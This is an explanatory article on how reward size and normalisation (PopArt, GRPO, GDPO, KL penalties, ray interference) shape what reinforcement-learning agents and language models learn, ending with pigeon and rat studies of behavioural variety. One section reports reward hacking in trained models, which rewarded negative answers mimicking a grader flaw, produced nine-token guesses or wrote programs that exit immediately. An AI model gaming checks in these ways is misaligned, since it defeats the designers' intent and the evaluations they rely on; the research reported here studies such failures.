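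Multiplying every reward by ten makes every advantage, and so the update, ten times as large. Multiplying the step size by ten would have the same effect. Suppose the travel agent books on half its hard trips and the step size α is 0.1. With rewards of 8 for booking and 2 for stopping, the score for booking rises by 0.15 and the score for stopping falls by the same amount, so the probability of booking goes from 50% to 57%. With rewards of 80 and 20, each score changes by 1.5 and the probability goes from 50% to 95%.

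The best policy is the same in both cases, but the agent may fail to learn it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested this on Catch, a simple game, by multiplying all rewards by a constant. It compared A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, with a version with PopArt, which normalises rewards. Each figure below is an average over 12 runs, and random play scores close to zero.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
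|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

A2C played almost perfectly at the ordinary reward scale but learned essentially nothing at the larger and smaller ones. PopArt fixed the problem for large rewards but not for small ones.

In a deep network, updates can grow faster than the reward. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) analyses a network that learns to predict values. If the values double, the updates to the last layer double, but the updates to the layers below quadruple, because the errors are twice as large and reach those layers through last-layer weights that have also doubled.

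Other parts of modern training can hide these effects. Adam, a widely used method for applying updates, divides each update by a running average of recent update sizes, so a constant change of scale largely cancels out. PPO stops pushing an action's probability further in the favoured direction once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, from its value when the agent collected the data. This limits how much the agent changes in each round of training, but the changes can still add up over many rounds.

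When only one reward grows, the update can change direction as well as size. On the travel agent's hard trips, the update starts to favour booking in the third stage, when booking begins to earn more than stopping. That gap grows from 1 to 6 by the last stage, so the update for the same policy is six times as large. The later increases don't change the best policy for these trips, but without normalisation they move the agent towards it faster.

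### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model that already writes well, and they don't want it to lose that ability. They therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

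$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favours outputs that the reference policy rarely produced. At the optimum, the reward minus β log(π/π_ref) has to be the same for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, the agent could gain by shifting a little probability towards the higher one. Rearranging gives

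$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two options start out equally likely and β is 1. If the better one earns 1 more than the other, its final probability is 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Without the penalty, the best policy would choose the better option every time, however small the gap.

The penalty therefore smooths out the sudden switch between X and Y. The gap between them is 0.4*w* − 1, so if they start out equally likely, the optimum looks like this:

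| Task weight | Without a penalty | Probability of X, β = 0.1 | Probability of X, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always Y | 0.2% | 35% |
| 2 | Always Y | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | Always X | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | Always X | 99.8% | 65% |
| 8 | Always X | Over 99.9% | 90% |

With a strong penalty, behaviour shifts a little with each rise in the task weight, and the agent still chooses Y 10% of the time at the end. With a weak penalty, most of the change happens between weights of 2 and 3.

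With a penalty in the objective, the overall scale of the rewards matters even when all of them grow together. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that multiplying the rewards and the penalty's weight β by the same number leaves the optimum unchanged. Multiplying only the rewards by ten therefore changes the optimum in the same way as cutting β to a tenth. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the underlying fact that adding the same constant to all of a softmax's inputs is the only transformation that leaves its probabilities unchanged.

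The reward needed to change behaviour also depends on the reference policy. If the original model booked on only one hard trip in a million, the gap in reward would have to reach about 13.8, with β at 1, for the optimal policy to book on half of all hard trips. If the original model never booked, no finite reward could make booking part of the optimum, because the penalty would be infinite.

### Reward clipping and PopArt

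Atari video games gave researchers an early reason to control the size of rewards, because reward sizes vary widely between games. In Pong, each reward is 1 or −1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. DQN, an influential game-playing system from 2015, clipped rewards, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1.

Clipping keeps updates to a manageable size, but it changes the goal. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, an agent with clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, largely ignoring their size. With clipping, the travel agent would get 1 for booking and 1 for stopping throughout training. Raising the task reward from 1 to 8 would have no effect, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either action on a hard trip.

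van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as an alternative. It tracks the mean and standard deviation of the totals that the network has to predict, and trains the network on the normalised versions. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the network outputs 2, which stands for a predicted total of 2. If the mean moves to 4 and the standard deviation to 2, PopArt changes the output to −1, which still stands for 2.

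PopArt also makes a sudden rise in reward less dangerous, because it updates its running averages before it trains the network. If each new total has a weight of one in 10,000 in those averages, no normalised total can exceed 100, however large the reward.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games and kept separate statistics for each game. They scored agents on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. With the original rewards, the median score was 0.3% without PopArt and 107% with it. With clipped rewards, the median was 59.7% without PopArt and 110.7% with it.

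The agent never had to give up points in one game to score in another, but all the games in this experiment shared one network. Hessel and colleagues explain that games with larger totals produce larger updates, so the network learns more from them. A game's total depends on the size of each reward, how often rewards come, and how well the agent plays. Clipping doesn't remove differences in frequency or skill, which may be why PopArt still helped.

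### What GRPO removes

GRPO, the method for language models that compares several answers to one prompt, normalises rewards within each group of answers. For answer *i*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the travel agent attempts the same hard trip four times, booking twice and stopping twice. The rewards are 8, 8, 2 and 2, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so booking has an advantage of +1 and stopping has −1. If all the rewards are ten times as large, the mean is 50, the standard deviation is 30, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a single reward by a positive number leaves its normalised values unchanged. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid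 dividing by zero, so the rule fails for extremely small rewards.)

When a group contains only two different totals, even raising one of several rewards may have no effect. With a task reward of 3, the four attempts above earn 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Raising the task reward from 3 to 8 in five steps would not change the agent's training on such groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in the extreme case, a group of two, GRPO keeps only which answer did better.

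With three different totals, a change to one reward matters again. Suppose one attempt books and earns the task reward, one stops and earns 2, and one crashes and earns nothing:

| Task reward | Advantage of booking | Advantage of stopping | Advantage of crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.07 | +0.27 | −1.34 |
| 8 | +1.37 | −0.39 | −0.98 |
| 80 | +1.41 | −0.68 | −0.73 |

Training encourages stopping when the task reward is 3 and discourages it when the task reward is 8. The difference between stopping and crashing also shrinks, from 1.60 at a task reward of 3 to 0.59 at 8 and 0.05 at 80, although stopping always earns 2 more. At 80, the agent would learn almost nothing from this group about stopping being better than crashing. A large reward can therefore lead an agent to neglect a smaller one even where the best policy would not.

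GRPO also differs from PPO in how a larger reward affects the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues explain that PPO training for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before calculating advantages, so a larger reward makes the penalty relatively weaker. GRPO normalises the reward alone and applies the penalty separately. Multiplying a single reward by ten therefore leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged, and the formula with *r*/β no longer predicts the effect of the larger reward.

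Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose answers receive similar rewards. With the division, a single right answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.6, while four right answers have an advantage of 1 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that removing the division reduces what the model learns from hard questions with only a few right answers. Removing it also makes larger rewards produce larger updates again.

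### Weight times spread

When designers use several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up and then normalises the total. Golan and colleagues worked out how much each reward then influences the advantage. Let reward *m* have weight *w*ₘ and standard deviation, or spread, σₘ within the group. The influence of rewards *m* and *n*, measured by how much the advantage changes when each reward improves by one standard deviation, has the ratio

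$$\frac{\text{influence of } m}{\text{influence of } n} = \frac{w_m\,\sigma_m}{w_n\,\sigma_n}$$

Suppose a task reward and a care reward each have a weight of 1 and vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. The standard deviation of their sum is the square root of 0.25 + 0.01, or 0.51. An answer one standard deviation better on the task gains 0.98 in advantage, while an answer one standard deviation better on care gains only 0.20. The task reward has five times the influence, so the designer would have to raise the weight on care to 5 to make them equal.

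These spreads depend partly on the agent's own behaviour. Over a large group, a reward of 1 or 0 has a spread of 0.5 if the agent earns it half the time, and about 0.1 if the agent earns it 99% of the time. In a small group, every answer will usually earn the 99% reward, so that reward will contribute nothing to the update. The same happens to a reward that the agent almost never earns.

A reward with a large spread also shrinks the contribution of the others, because they all share one denominator. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give an example with three rewards in which one accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. From their figures, scoring one standard deviation higher on either of the smaller rewards adds 0.11 to an answer's advantage, compared with about 0.50 if the large reward were absent. They replace the denominator with one that depends on how strongly the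 rewards are correlated, not on their size, and report better results on several coding and tool-use tests. With this change, the overall scale matters again, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the advantages by ten.

Golan and colleagues describe the effect of unequal spreads as a distortion of the designer's preferences. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, argue that this depends on what the weights mean. If a weight gives the worth of one point of reward, adding the rewards before normalising is correct, because a reward that varies more offers more points to gain. If designers instead want equally weighted goals to have equal influence on training, they should normalise each reward separately before adding. Neither interpretation is wrong, but a designer who wants equal influence and adds the rewards before normalising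 may get an agent that largely ignores one of its goals.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, found this kind of neglect in translation. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for being easy to read. The table gives the results for a Llama model with three billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original model |
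|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

With GRPO, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Instead, it rewrote the English text in simpler English, which earned a readability score of 0.99 in one example. The last column shows how often a second language model, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations. A version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation also lost accuracy, scoring 0.63, as we would expect if the imbalance arises when the rewards are added.

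GRPO also made translations by Sarashina, a Japanese model, more readable but less accurate. In this case, however, the judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 66% of the time. With separate normalisation, the figure was 77%.

Ichihara and colleagues also showed that a reward's large spread can come from noise rather than from larger differences between actions. In a simulated choice among 50 actions, three rewards had the same best action but had random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward dominated GRPO's advantages although it was the least informative. GRPO learned more slowly than the version that normalises each reward separately, and had particular trouble improving the two less noisy rewards.

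Golan and colleagues report something similar for pictures. They trained an image model that takes the reward weights as an input, so a user can move between photographs and sketches. When they added the rewards together before normalising, the pictures jumped from one style to the other as the weights changed, and equal weights gave something close to a photograph. Normalising each reward separately produced a blend of the two styles. The two versions also combined the rewards at different points in the algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

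### Where the multiplier goes

When each reward is normalised separately, the effect of increasing one depends on whether the increase comes before or after normalisation. If designers raise the travel agent's task reward from 1 to 8 before normalising it, normalisation cancels the increase. If they normalise first and then multiply by a weight that rises from 1 to 8, the task's influence relative to the spending limit grows eightfold. *Decomposer* (2026) describes a method that applies weights after normalisation. The method, GDPO, is a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward within the group, adds the weighted results and then normalises again across the whole batch. The final normalisation limits the overall size of the update but preserves the ratio between the rewards. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues,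 2025) uses a similar rescaling for robots, dividing all the advantages by one shared number to preserve their relative sizes.

Normalising each reward separately has its own bias, because dividing by a small spread magnifies small differences. Olaleye and colleagues show that a reward's effective weight in GDPO is its assigned weight divided by its spread on that prompt. This matters mainly for continuous rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of four answers, the spread is always 0.50 or 0.58, unless all four answers earn the same reward.

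When two rewards are correlated, as when correct answers are usually also well formatted, the variation they share enters their sum twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by removing the correlation before adding the rewards. They found that, for rewards with weights *a* and *b*, the correction turns the one with the smaller weight into a penalty when the correlation exceeds 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²). In a maths experiment with weights of 1 and 0.3, that threshold was 0.55 and the actual correlation was about 0.98. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

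By the same formula, equal weights never cause a reversal, but weights of 8 and 1 cause one at any correlation above 0.25. A designer who uses this correction and raises only the task weight could train the agent against a goal that the reward still nominally supports.

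## How one reward wins during training

A reward can take over an agent's behaviour without being larger than the others. If one goal is easier to learn, the agent may learn it first and get worse at the rest in the meantime. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows how this happens in an example small enough to solve exactly.

### Two goals that share parameters

The example has two situations and two actions. Each situation has a different right action, which always earns 1. The travel agent would face a similar task if it had to use a rail website for train trips and an airline website for flights. One policy can choose the right action in both situations every time, so these goals don't conflict the way booking and stopping do on a hard trip.

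The agent has three adjustable numbers, or parameters. The first, θ₁, affects only train trips and the second, θ₂, affects only flights. The third, θ₃, is a general leaning towards the rail website, and both kinds of trip share it. The probabilities of a right choice for trains and for flights are

$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

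Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises *J*₁ + *J*₂. Each goal contributes its own gradient, the direction that raises it fastest:

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,\,0,\,1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,\,1,\,-1)$$

Learning about trains pushes the shared parameter up, and learning about flights pushes it down. Schaul and colleagues measure this conflict by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In this example, the cosine is −1/2 throughout training.

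The agent also learns only from its own choices. If it rarely picks the rail website for a train trip, it rarely gets the reward that would teach it to do so. This is why each gradient contains the factor *J*(1 − *J*), which is 0.09 when the agent succeeds 10% of the time and 0.21 when it succeeds 30% of the time. When success rates are low, the goal the agent achieves more often therefore has more influence on the shared parameter.

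Let *g*₁ stand for the factor *J*₁(1 − *J*₁) and *g*₂ for *J*₂(1 − *J*₂). Together, the two effects give the rate at which success on train trips changes:

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

The first term is how much the agent learns about trains, and the second is the damage from learning about flights. When 2*g*₁ is less than *g*₂, the damage exceeds the learning, so success on train trips falls. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region because only one goal improves there.

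Suppose the agent starts with 10% success on trains and 30% on flights. The table shows how fast each success rate would initially change under three kinds of training. Only the signs and the comparisons within a row matter.

| Training | Trains (10%) | Flights (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameter, learning from its own choices | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| No shared parameter, learning from its own choices | +0.008 | +0.044 |
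| Shared parameter, shown the right choice each time | +0.099 | +0.105 |

Without the shared parameter, flights still improve faster, but this no longer interferes with learning about trains. In the last row, the gradients conflict as much as before, but both goals improve at nearly the same rate because the agent doesn't have to find the right choice by itself. Having the agent choose websites at random during training has the same effect, because it then tries the right one half the time in both situations. In simulations, Schaul and colleagues found that removing either the sharing or the dependence on the agent's own choices eliminated the problem.

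### A long wait for the second goal

The dominance in this example is temporary. Once the agent almost always gets flights right, it has little left to learn about them, and trains start to improve. But by then success on trains may be very low, so the agent seldom earns the reward it needs to learn from. Overall performance stays almost flat for a long time, which Schaul and colleagues call a plateau. With flights at 99% and trains at 1%, total success rises more than 600 times more slowly than when both are at 50%.

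Such plateaus were common in the simulations. When average success across the two situations started at 10%, about half of the runs hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower. With eight situations that all interfered with each other, the agent typically learned the last several one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the one before.

The only stable end point is an agent that gets both situations right, so in this example more training removes the dominance. An engineer who stopped training during a plateau would see an agent with one goal, even though its rewards had been equal throughout.

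Increasing the reward for the weaker goal would help, but the increase might have to be large. If the reward for trains is *w* times the reward for flights, success on trains falls whenever 2*wJ*₁(1 − *J*₁) is less than *J*₂(1 − *J*₂). When the agent succeeds on 10% of trains and 30% of flights, a *w* of 1.2 is enough to prevent the fall. When it succeeds on only 1% of trains and the same 30% of flights, success on trains would still fall at first even with a *w* of 10.

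Schaul and colleagues note that many large reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, and that sharing parameters often helps because learning one skill can improve another. They don't claim that ray interference occurs in every system.

### Easy and hard problems in language models

Language models share nearly all their parameters between tasks, and they usually learn from their own answers. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for ray interference in a four-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, with the same reward for every correct answer. They trained the model on hard problems, each of which it had failed in all of 128 attempts, either alone or mixed with an equal number of easy problems, which it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model made faster progress on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off and ended up solving fewer of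 them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Adding still easier problems made the result worse.

They also trained the model on just two problems, one easy and one hard. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. An equally easy but closely related problem slowed it much less, as we would expect if the slowdown came from conflicting updates and not just from time spent on the easy problem.

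A larger reward for the hard problems would have made little difference at the start, because the model almost never produced a correct answer that could earn it. Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution on some attempts let it earn the reward often enough to learn, and it later solved more of the problems without help.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found interference in ordinary mathematics training too. During training, the model became more accurate on its first attempt. But after about 300 steps, it could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training, and the number kept falling. They estimated that updates increasingly made correct solutions to problems outside the batch less likely. The model improved on problems it could already solve, which made it worse at those it seldom solved. Unlike in the two-website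 example, performance on the neglected problems did not recover before training ended.

### Short answers before correct ones

In those experiments, the competing goals were different problems, whereas Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models on two rewards for the same answer. An answer earned 1 for being correct and another 1 for being no longer than 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The models trained for 500 steps with either GRPO, which normalised the sum of the rewards, or GDPO, which normalised each reward separately.

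A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps under both GDPO and GRPO. Its correctness fell during that time, even though the length and correctness rewards had the same size and weight. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues next tried to protect correctness by reducing the weight on length. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on several problem sets, including AIME, a difficult American school competition. Before training, 85.6% of the model's AIME answers were over the length limit.

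| Weight on length | GRPO: AIME correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: AIME correct | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed how often the model broke the limit. At a weight of 0.25, violations rose clearly on AIME, but on MATH, which is easier, they stayed at 0.5% or below with both methods. Accuracy on AIME rose as the weight fell, by about three points with GRPO, but the competition has so few questions that small differences mean little.

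### Paying for length only when the answer is right

Since changing the weight had so little effect, Liu and colleagues changed the condition for earning the length reward. In the new version, an answer earned it only if it was also correct. A wrong answer earned nothing, a correct long answer earned 1, and a correct short answer earned 2. This avoids the reversal in *EvoIdeator*, where meeting enough secondary objectives could make up for missing a primary one. The results on AIME for the seven-billion-parameter model were:

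| Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition raised accuracy with both methods but also led to more long answers. Correctness now dipped only slightly at the start of training. Changing the weight also began to have the effect a designer would expect. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.25, violations on AIME rose from 29.2% to 51.2% with GRPO and from 12.3% to 32.8% with GDPO.

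Liu and colleagues conclude that the difference in difficulty between the two goals outweighed the difference in their weights. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Compared with ordinary GDPO, the conditioned version gained 4.6 percentage points in correctness but kept to the length limit 12.1 points less often. Under the original reward, that exchange increases the total only if the weight on length is below about 0.38, so at weights of 0.5 and above, the model that sacrificed accuracy for short answers earned more reward. This estimate is rough because AIME was used for testing, not training, but it fits the rise in violations at a weight of 0.25. The early dip in correctness is better evidence that ease of learning matters, because correctness later recovered with GDPO although the rewards had not changed.

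The travel agent's designers could likewise give the task reward only for bookings within the spending limit. Booking on a hard trip would then earn nothing and stopping would still earn 2, so raising the task reward from 1 to 8 would give the agent no reason to overspend.

### A small reward that wins permanently

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of an easy reward beating a larger one. The models were trained on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and a second that was much easier to earn. In one version, the second reward was for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it imitated a flaw in a grading program by rewarding any negative final answer, even though only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct after training.

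| Training | 1.7B model, short | 1.7B model, negative | 4B model, short | 4B model, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Correctness reward only | 48% | 48% | 63% | 63% |
| Equal weights | 14% | 3% | 22% | 4% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20% | 4% | 21% | 62% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 15% | 3% | 22% | 2% |
| Second reward only if correct | 45% | 49% | 58% | 63% |

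With equal weights, the models stopped solving the problems. In the short version, they wrote about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. In the negative version, nearly every final answer was negative. Llama models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model also collapsed when negative answers earned a reward. Li and colleagues also trained models to write programs, rewarding programs that finished within three milliseconds. Most of the resulting programs exited immediately without doing anything.

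One reward wins partly because a reliable reward is worth more on average than an unreliable one of the same size. Suppose a quick guess is always short and is right 10% of the time, while a worked solution is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If being right and being short each earn a reward of 1, the guess earns 1.1 on average and the worked solution 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this choice, GRPO's average updates always lead to the guess in the end. In their example, worked solutions start out nine times as common as guesses and at first become even more common, but guesses still take over.

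If the easy reward's only advantage were reliability, a larger correctness reward would overcome it. In this example, a correctness reward of 1.2 would make the worked solution the better choice. But when Li and colleagues gave correctness nine times the weight of negative answers, the smaller model still collapsed into pursuing the easy reward. By the end of training, it earned the correctness reward on only 2 to 3% of held-out problems, compared with 31% for a model trained on correctness alone. Its weighted total was about 0.12, less than half the roughly 0.28 that the other model's behaviour would have earned.

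GRPO's normalisation helps explain how one reward wins, because it cancels the reward's weight in any group of attempts with only two different reward totals. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and one gives a negative answer, that attempt has the same advantage whether the weight of the negative-answer reward is 0.1 or 0.5. Each such update makes negative answers more common and leaves fewer groups that contain a correct answer, so the weight matters less and less. A smaller weight delayed the collapse of the 1.7-billion-parameter model but didn't prevent it.

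The larger model did not collapse when the negative-answer reward had a weight of 0.1, perhaps because it solved more problems and so had fewer groups without a correct answer. But it collapsed at the same weight when the second reward was for short answers. A weight that works for one model or reward may therefore fail for another.

Conditioning the second reward on correctness prevented the collapse in all four cases. It also kept some of the brevity reward's benefit, with answers 33% shorter for the smaller model and 44% shorter for the larger one than with correctness training alone. However, a correct answer has to earn some reward even when it doesn't earn the second one. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, the models went back to nine-token guesses, which were correct often enough to earn the reward occasionally.

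### Results that depend on the task

Normalising each reward separately made no difference in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but it prevented a decline in another study. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe pictures, with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. When they added the rewards before normalising, the model did worse on all three tests than it had before training. On one that measures accuracy and completeness, its score fell from 43.3 to 38.0. When they normalised each reward first, that score rose to 52.0 instead.

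A condition on a reward has to rule out the particular shortcut that makes the reward easy to earn. A model that writes descriptions, for example, can easily avoid mistakes by leaving things out. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues counted the writing reward only if a caption was at most three times as long as a reference caption. The model's captions became much shorter than they had been before training, and it scored 39.4 on the same test. When they also required captions to be at least half the reference length, the model wrote far more and scored 54.0.

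On mathematics tasks, Olaleye and colleagues found that separate normalisation averaged 0.446 on held-out accuracy with three rewards, compared with 0.397 for ordinary GRPO. With four rewards, GRPO scored slightly higher in both of the runs they tested.

The reward that looks easier doesn't always win. Liu and colleagues also trained small models to call software tools, the closest of these experiments to training an agent. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, while the reward for the right format was 0 or 1. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to make correct calls about as well as it did with GDPO, but it never produced the right format in the final test. The wider range of the correctness reward may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO used the same two rewards and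 got the format right 76% of the time.

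## How larger rewards make behaviour less varied

One premise of the worry about escalating rewards is that a larger reward makes behaviour less varied. The travel agent could become less varied within one activity, by making every booking on one website, or across activities, by no longer answering travellers' questions so that it can make more bookings. Choice experiments, including those in which amygdala stimulation led rats to take one reward almost exclusively, mostly measure variety across activities or rewards. Experimenters measure variety within an activity by recording how an animal performs the same action each time, such as where on a screen a pigeon pecks.

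### Pigeons pecking for unlikely food

Animals vary their behaviour more when a familiar reward stops coming. This is hard to interpret, because they also get less food overall and respond less often. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010), in *Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation*, describe how Gharib, Derby and Roberts avoided this problem in a 2001 experiment. Each trial began with a period when a rat had a good chance of earning food by pressing a bar, followed by a period when it had no chance. The length of the rat's presses varied much more in the second period, although length had never affected whether a press earned food. Gharib, Derby and Roberts proposed that the less reward an animal expects, the more the form of its responses varies.

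Stahlman and colleagues tested whether the rule also applied to the place and timing of responses. Six pigeons pecked a coloured circle on a touchscreen, and each peck on the circle had a 20% chance of ending the trial. The colour showed how likely the trial was to end with food, from 100% down to 0.6%. Because the colours came in random order, the birds' hunger and recent meals were about the same for every colour. Each bird made about 80,000 pecks over 66 sessions.

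| Measure | Change as food became less likely |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position of pecks | More varied |
| Time between pecks | More varied |
| Vertical position of pecks | Less varied |
| Time before the first peck | Longer on average, but no more varied |
| Duration of each peck | No change |

The effect was clearest in the time between pecks, where the birds' average trend was 6.65 times its standard error, compared with 3.14 for horizontal position. Variation in both measures hardly changed as the chance of food fell from 100% to 12.5%, and most of the increase came between 12.5% and 4.4%.

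The extra variation in timing came from a few long pauses. When food was unlikely, roughly 2% of the gaps between pecks formed a separate group, typically lasting about 10 seconds, while the rest still lasted about one second. A bird that pauses for 10 seconds may be doing something else, so the variation in timing may partly reflect switching between activities.

The change in horizontal position is better evidence of variety within pecking. The birds hit the circle about as often when food was unlikely as when it was likely, and the pecks that missed also became more spread out. Only pecks on the circle counted, so if the birds had just aimed less carefully when there was little to gain, they would probably have hit it less often.

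### Larger, later and more likely food

*The modulation of operant variation* (Stahlman and Blaisdell, 2011) used the same method to test the effect of reward size. Six pigeons saw four colours, each signalling a 12.5% or 4.4% chance of either 2.8 or 25.2 seconds of access to grain. A fifth colour always led to the smaller amount. The birds had 163 one-hour sessions, and the analysis covered the last 143.

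Pecks varied most when the food reward was both small and unlikely. In that condition, the standard deviation of their horizontal position was 57 pixels, compared with an average of 41 in the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. The time between pecks also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.33. Reward size accounted for about 5% of the variance in timing and 3% in horizontal position, though the overall effect on horizontal position narrowly missed statistical significance. Vertical position did not change reliably.

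A larger reward therefore reduced variation only when food was very unlikely. We can see this by working out how much grain each colour offered on average:

| Chance of food | Access to grain | Average access per trial | Variation in pecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 2.8 seconds | 0.12 seconds | High |
| 12.5% | 2.8 seconds | 0.35 seconds | Low |
| 4.4% | 25.2 seconds | 1.11 seconds | Low |
| 12.5% | 25.2 seconds | 3.15 seconds | Low |

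The reward in the last row was nine times as large as in the second, but the birds' pecking was not reliably less varied. If the travel agent behaved like these pigeons, the first few increases in its task reward might make its behaviour less varied, and later increases might have no further effect.

The colours with larger rewards also gave the birds more food in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reward size from that of total food. A second experiment by Stahlman and Blaisdell avoided this problem by changing the delay before the food. With a 12.5% chance of immediate food, the standard deviation of horizontal position was 46 pixels. It averaged 80 pixels in the other three conditions, in which food was delayed by four seconds, less likely, or both. The standard deviation of timing was 0.30 in the first condition and 0.39 in the others. Delay accounted for about 10%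 of the variance in position and 3% in timing. Delaying a reward can thus make behaviour more varied even when the amount of food stays the same.

Slower pecking might explain some of the variation in timing, since the two occurred together in both experiments. Stahlman and Blaisdell found no reliable link between pecking rate and variation in where the birds pecked, although six birds are too few to rule one out.

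### Searching for something better

Stahlman and colleagues explain these results by proposing that animals vary their responses to search for better sources of food. An animal that changes how it responds risks losing the reward it already gets, but might find a better one. When the current reward is poor, the animal has less to lose and more to gain by changing.

This explanation also accounts for the measures that did not follow the rule. A pigeon gains nothing by varying how long it pecks, because the best way to pick up grain is the same whether grain is scarce or plentiful. It also has no reason to vary how it approaches the screen. The vertical results probably arose because the food hopper was below the screen, so the birds' pecks drifted downwards by varying amounts when food was certain. These explanations are plausible, but Stahlman and colleagues offered them after seeing the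 results.

Blaisdell, Stolyarova and Stahlman (2016), in *The Law of Expect or a Modified Law of Effect?*, describe a more direct measure of search. Rats looked for food buried in one of 16 cups, and a landmark showed them which cup to try. The cup indicated by one landmark always held food, while the cup indicated by another held food on only 20% of trials. When the landmark was less reliable, the rats searched more of the other cups before trying the one it indicated. They varied where they looked, but they were still looking for food.

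An animal might also narrow its behaviour without expecting a reward. Blaisdell and colleagues simulated agents in which rewarding one action strengthened it and made it suppress the others. This reproduced more of the animal results than strengthening without suppression did, but not all of them. The researchers concluded that neither this mechanism nor expectation alone could explain the results.

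### Rewarding variety itself

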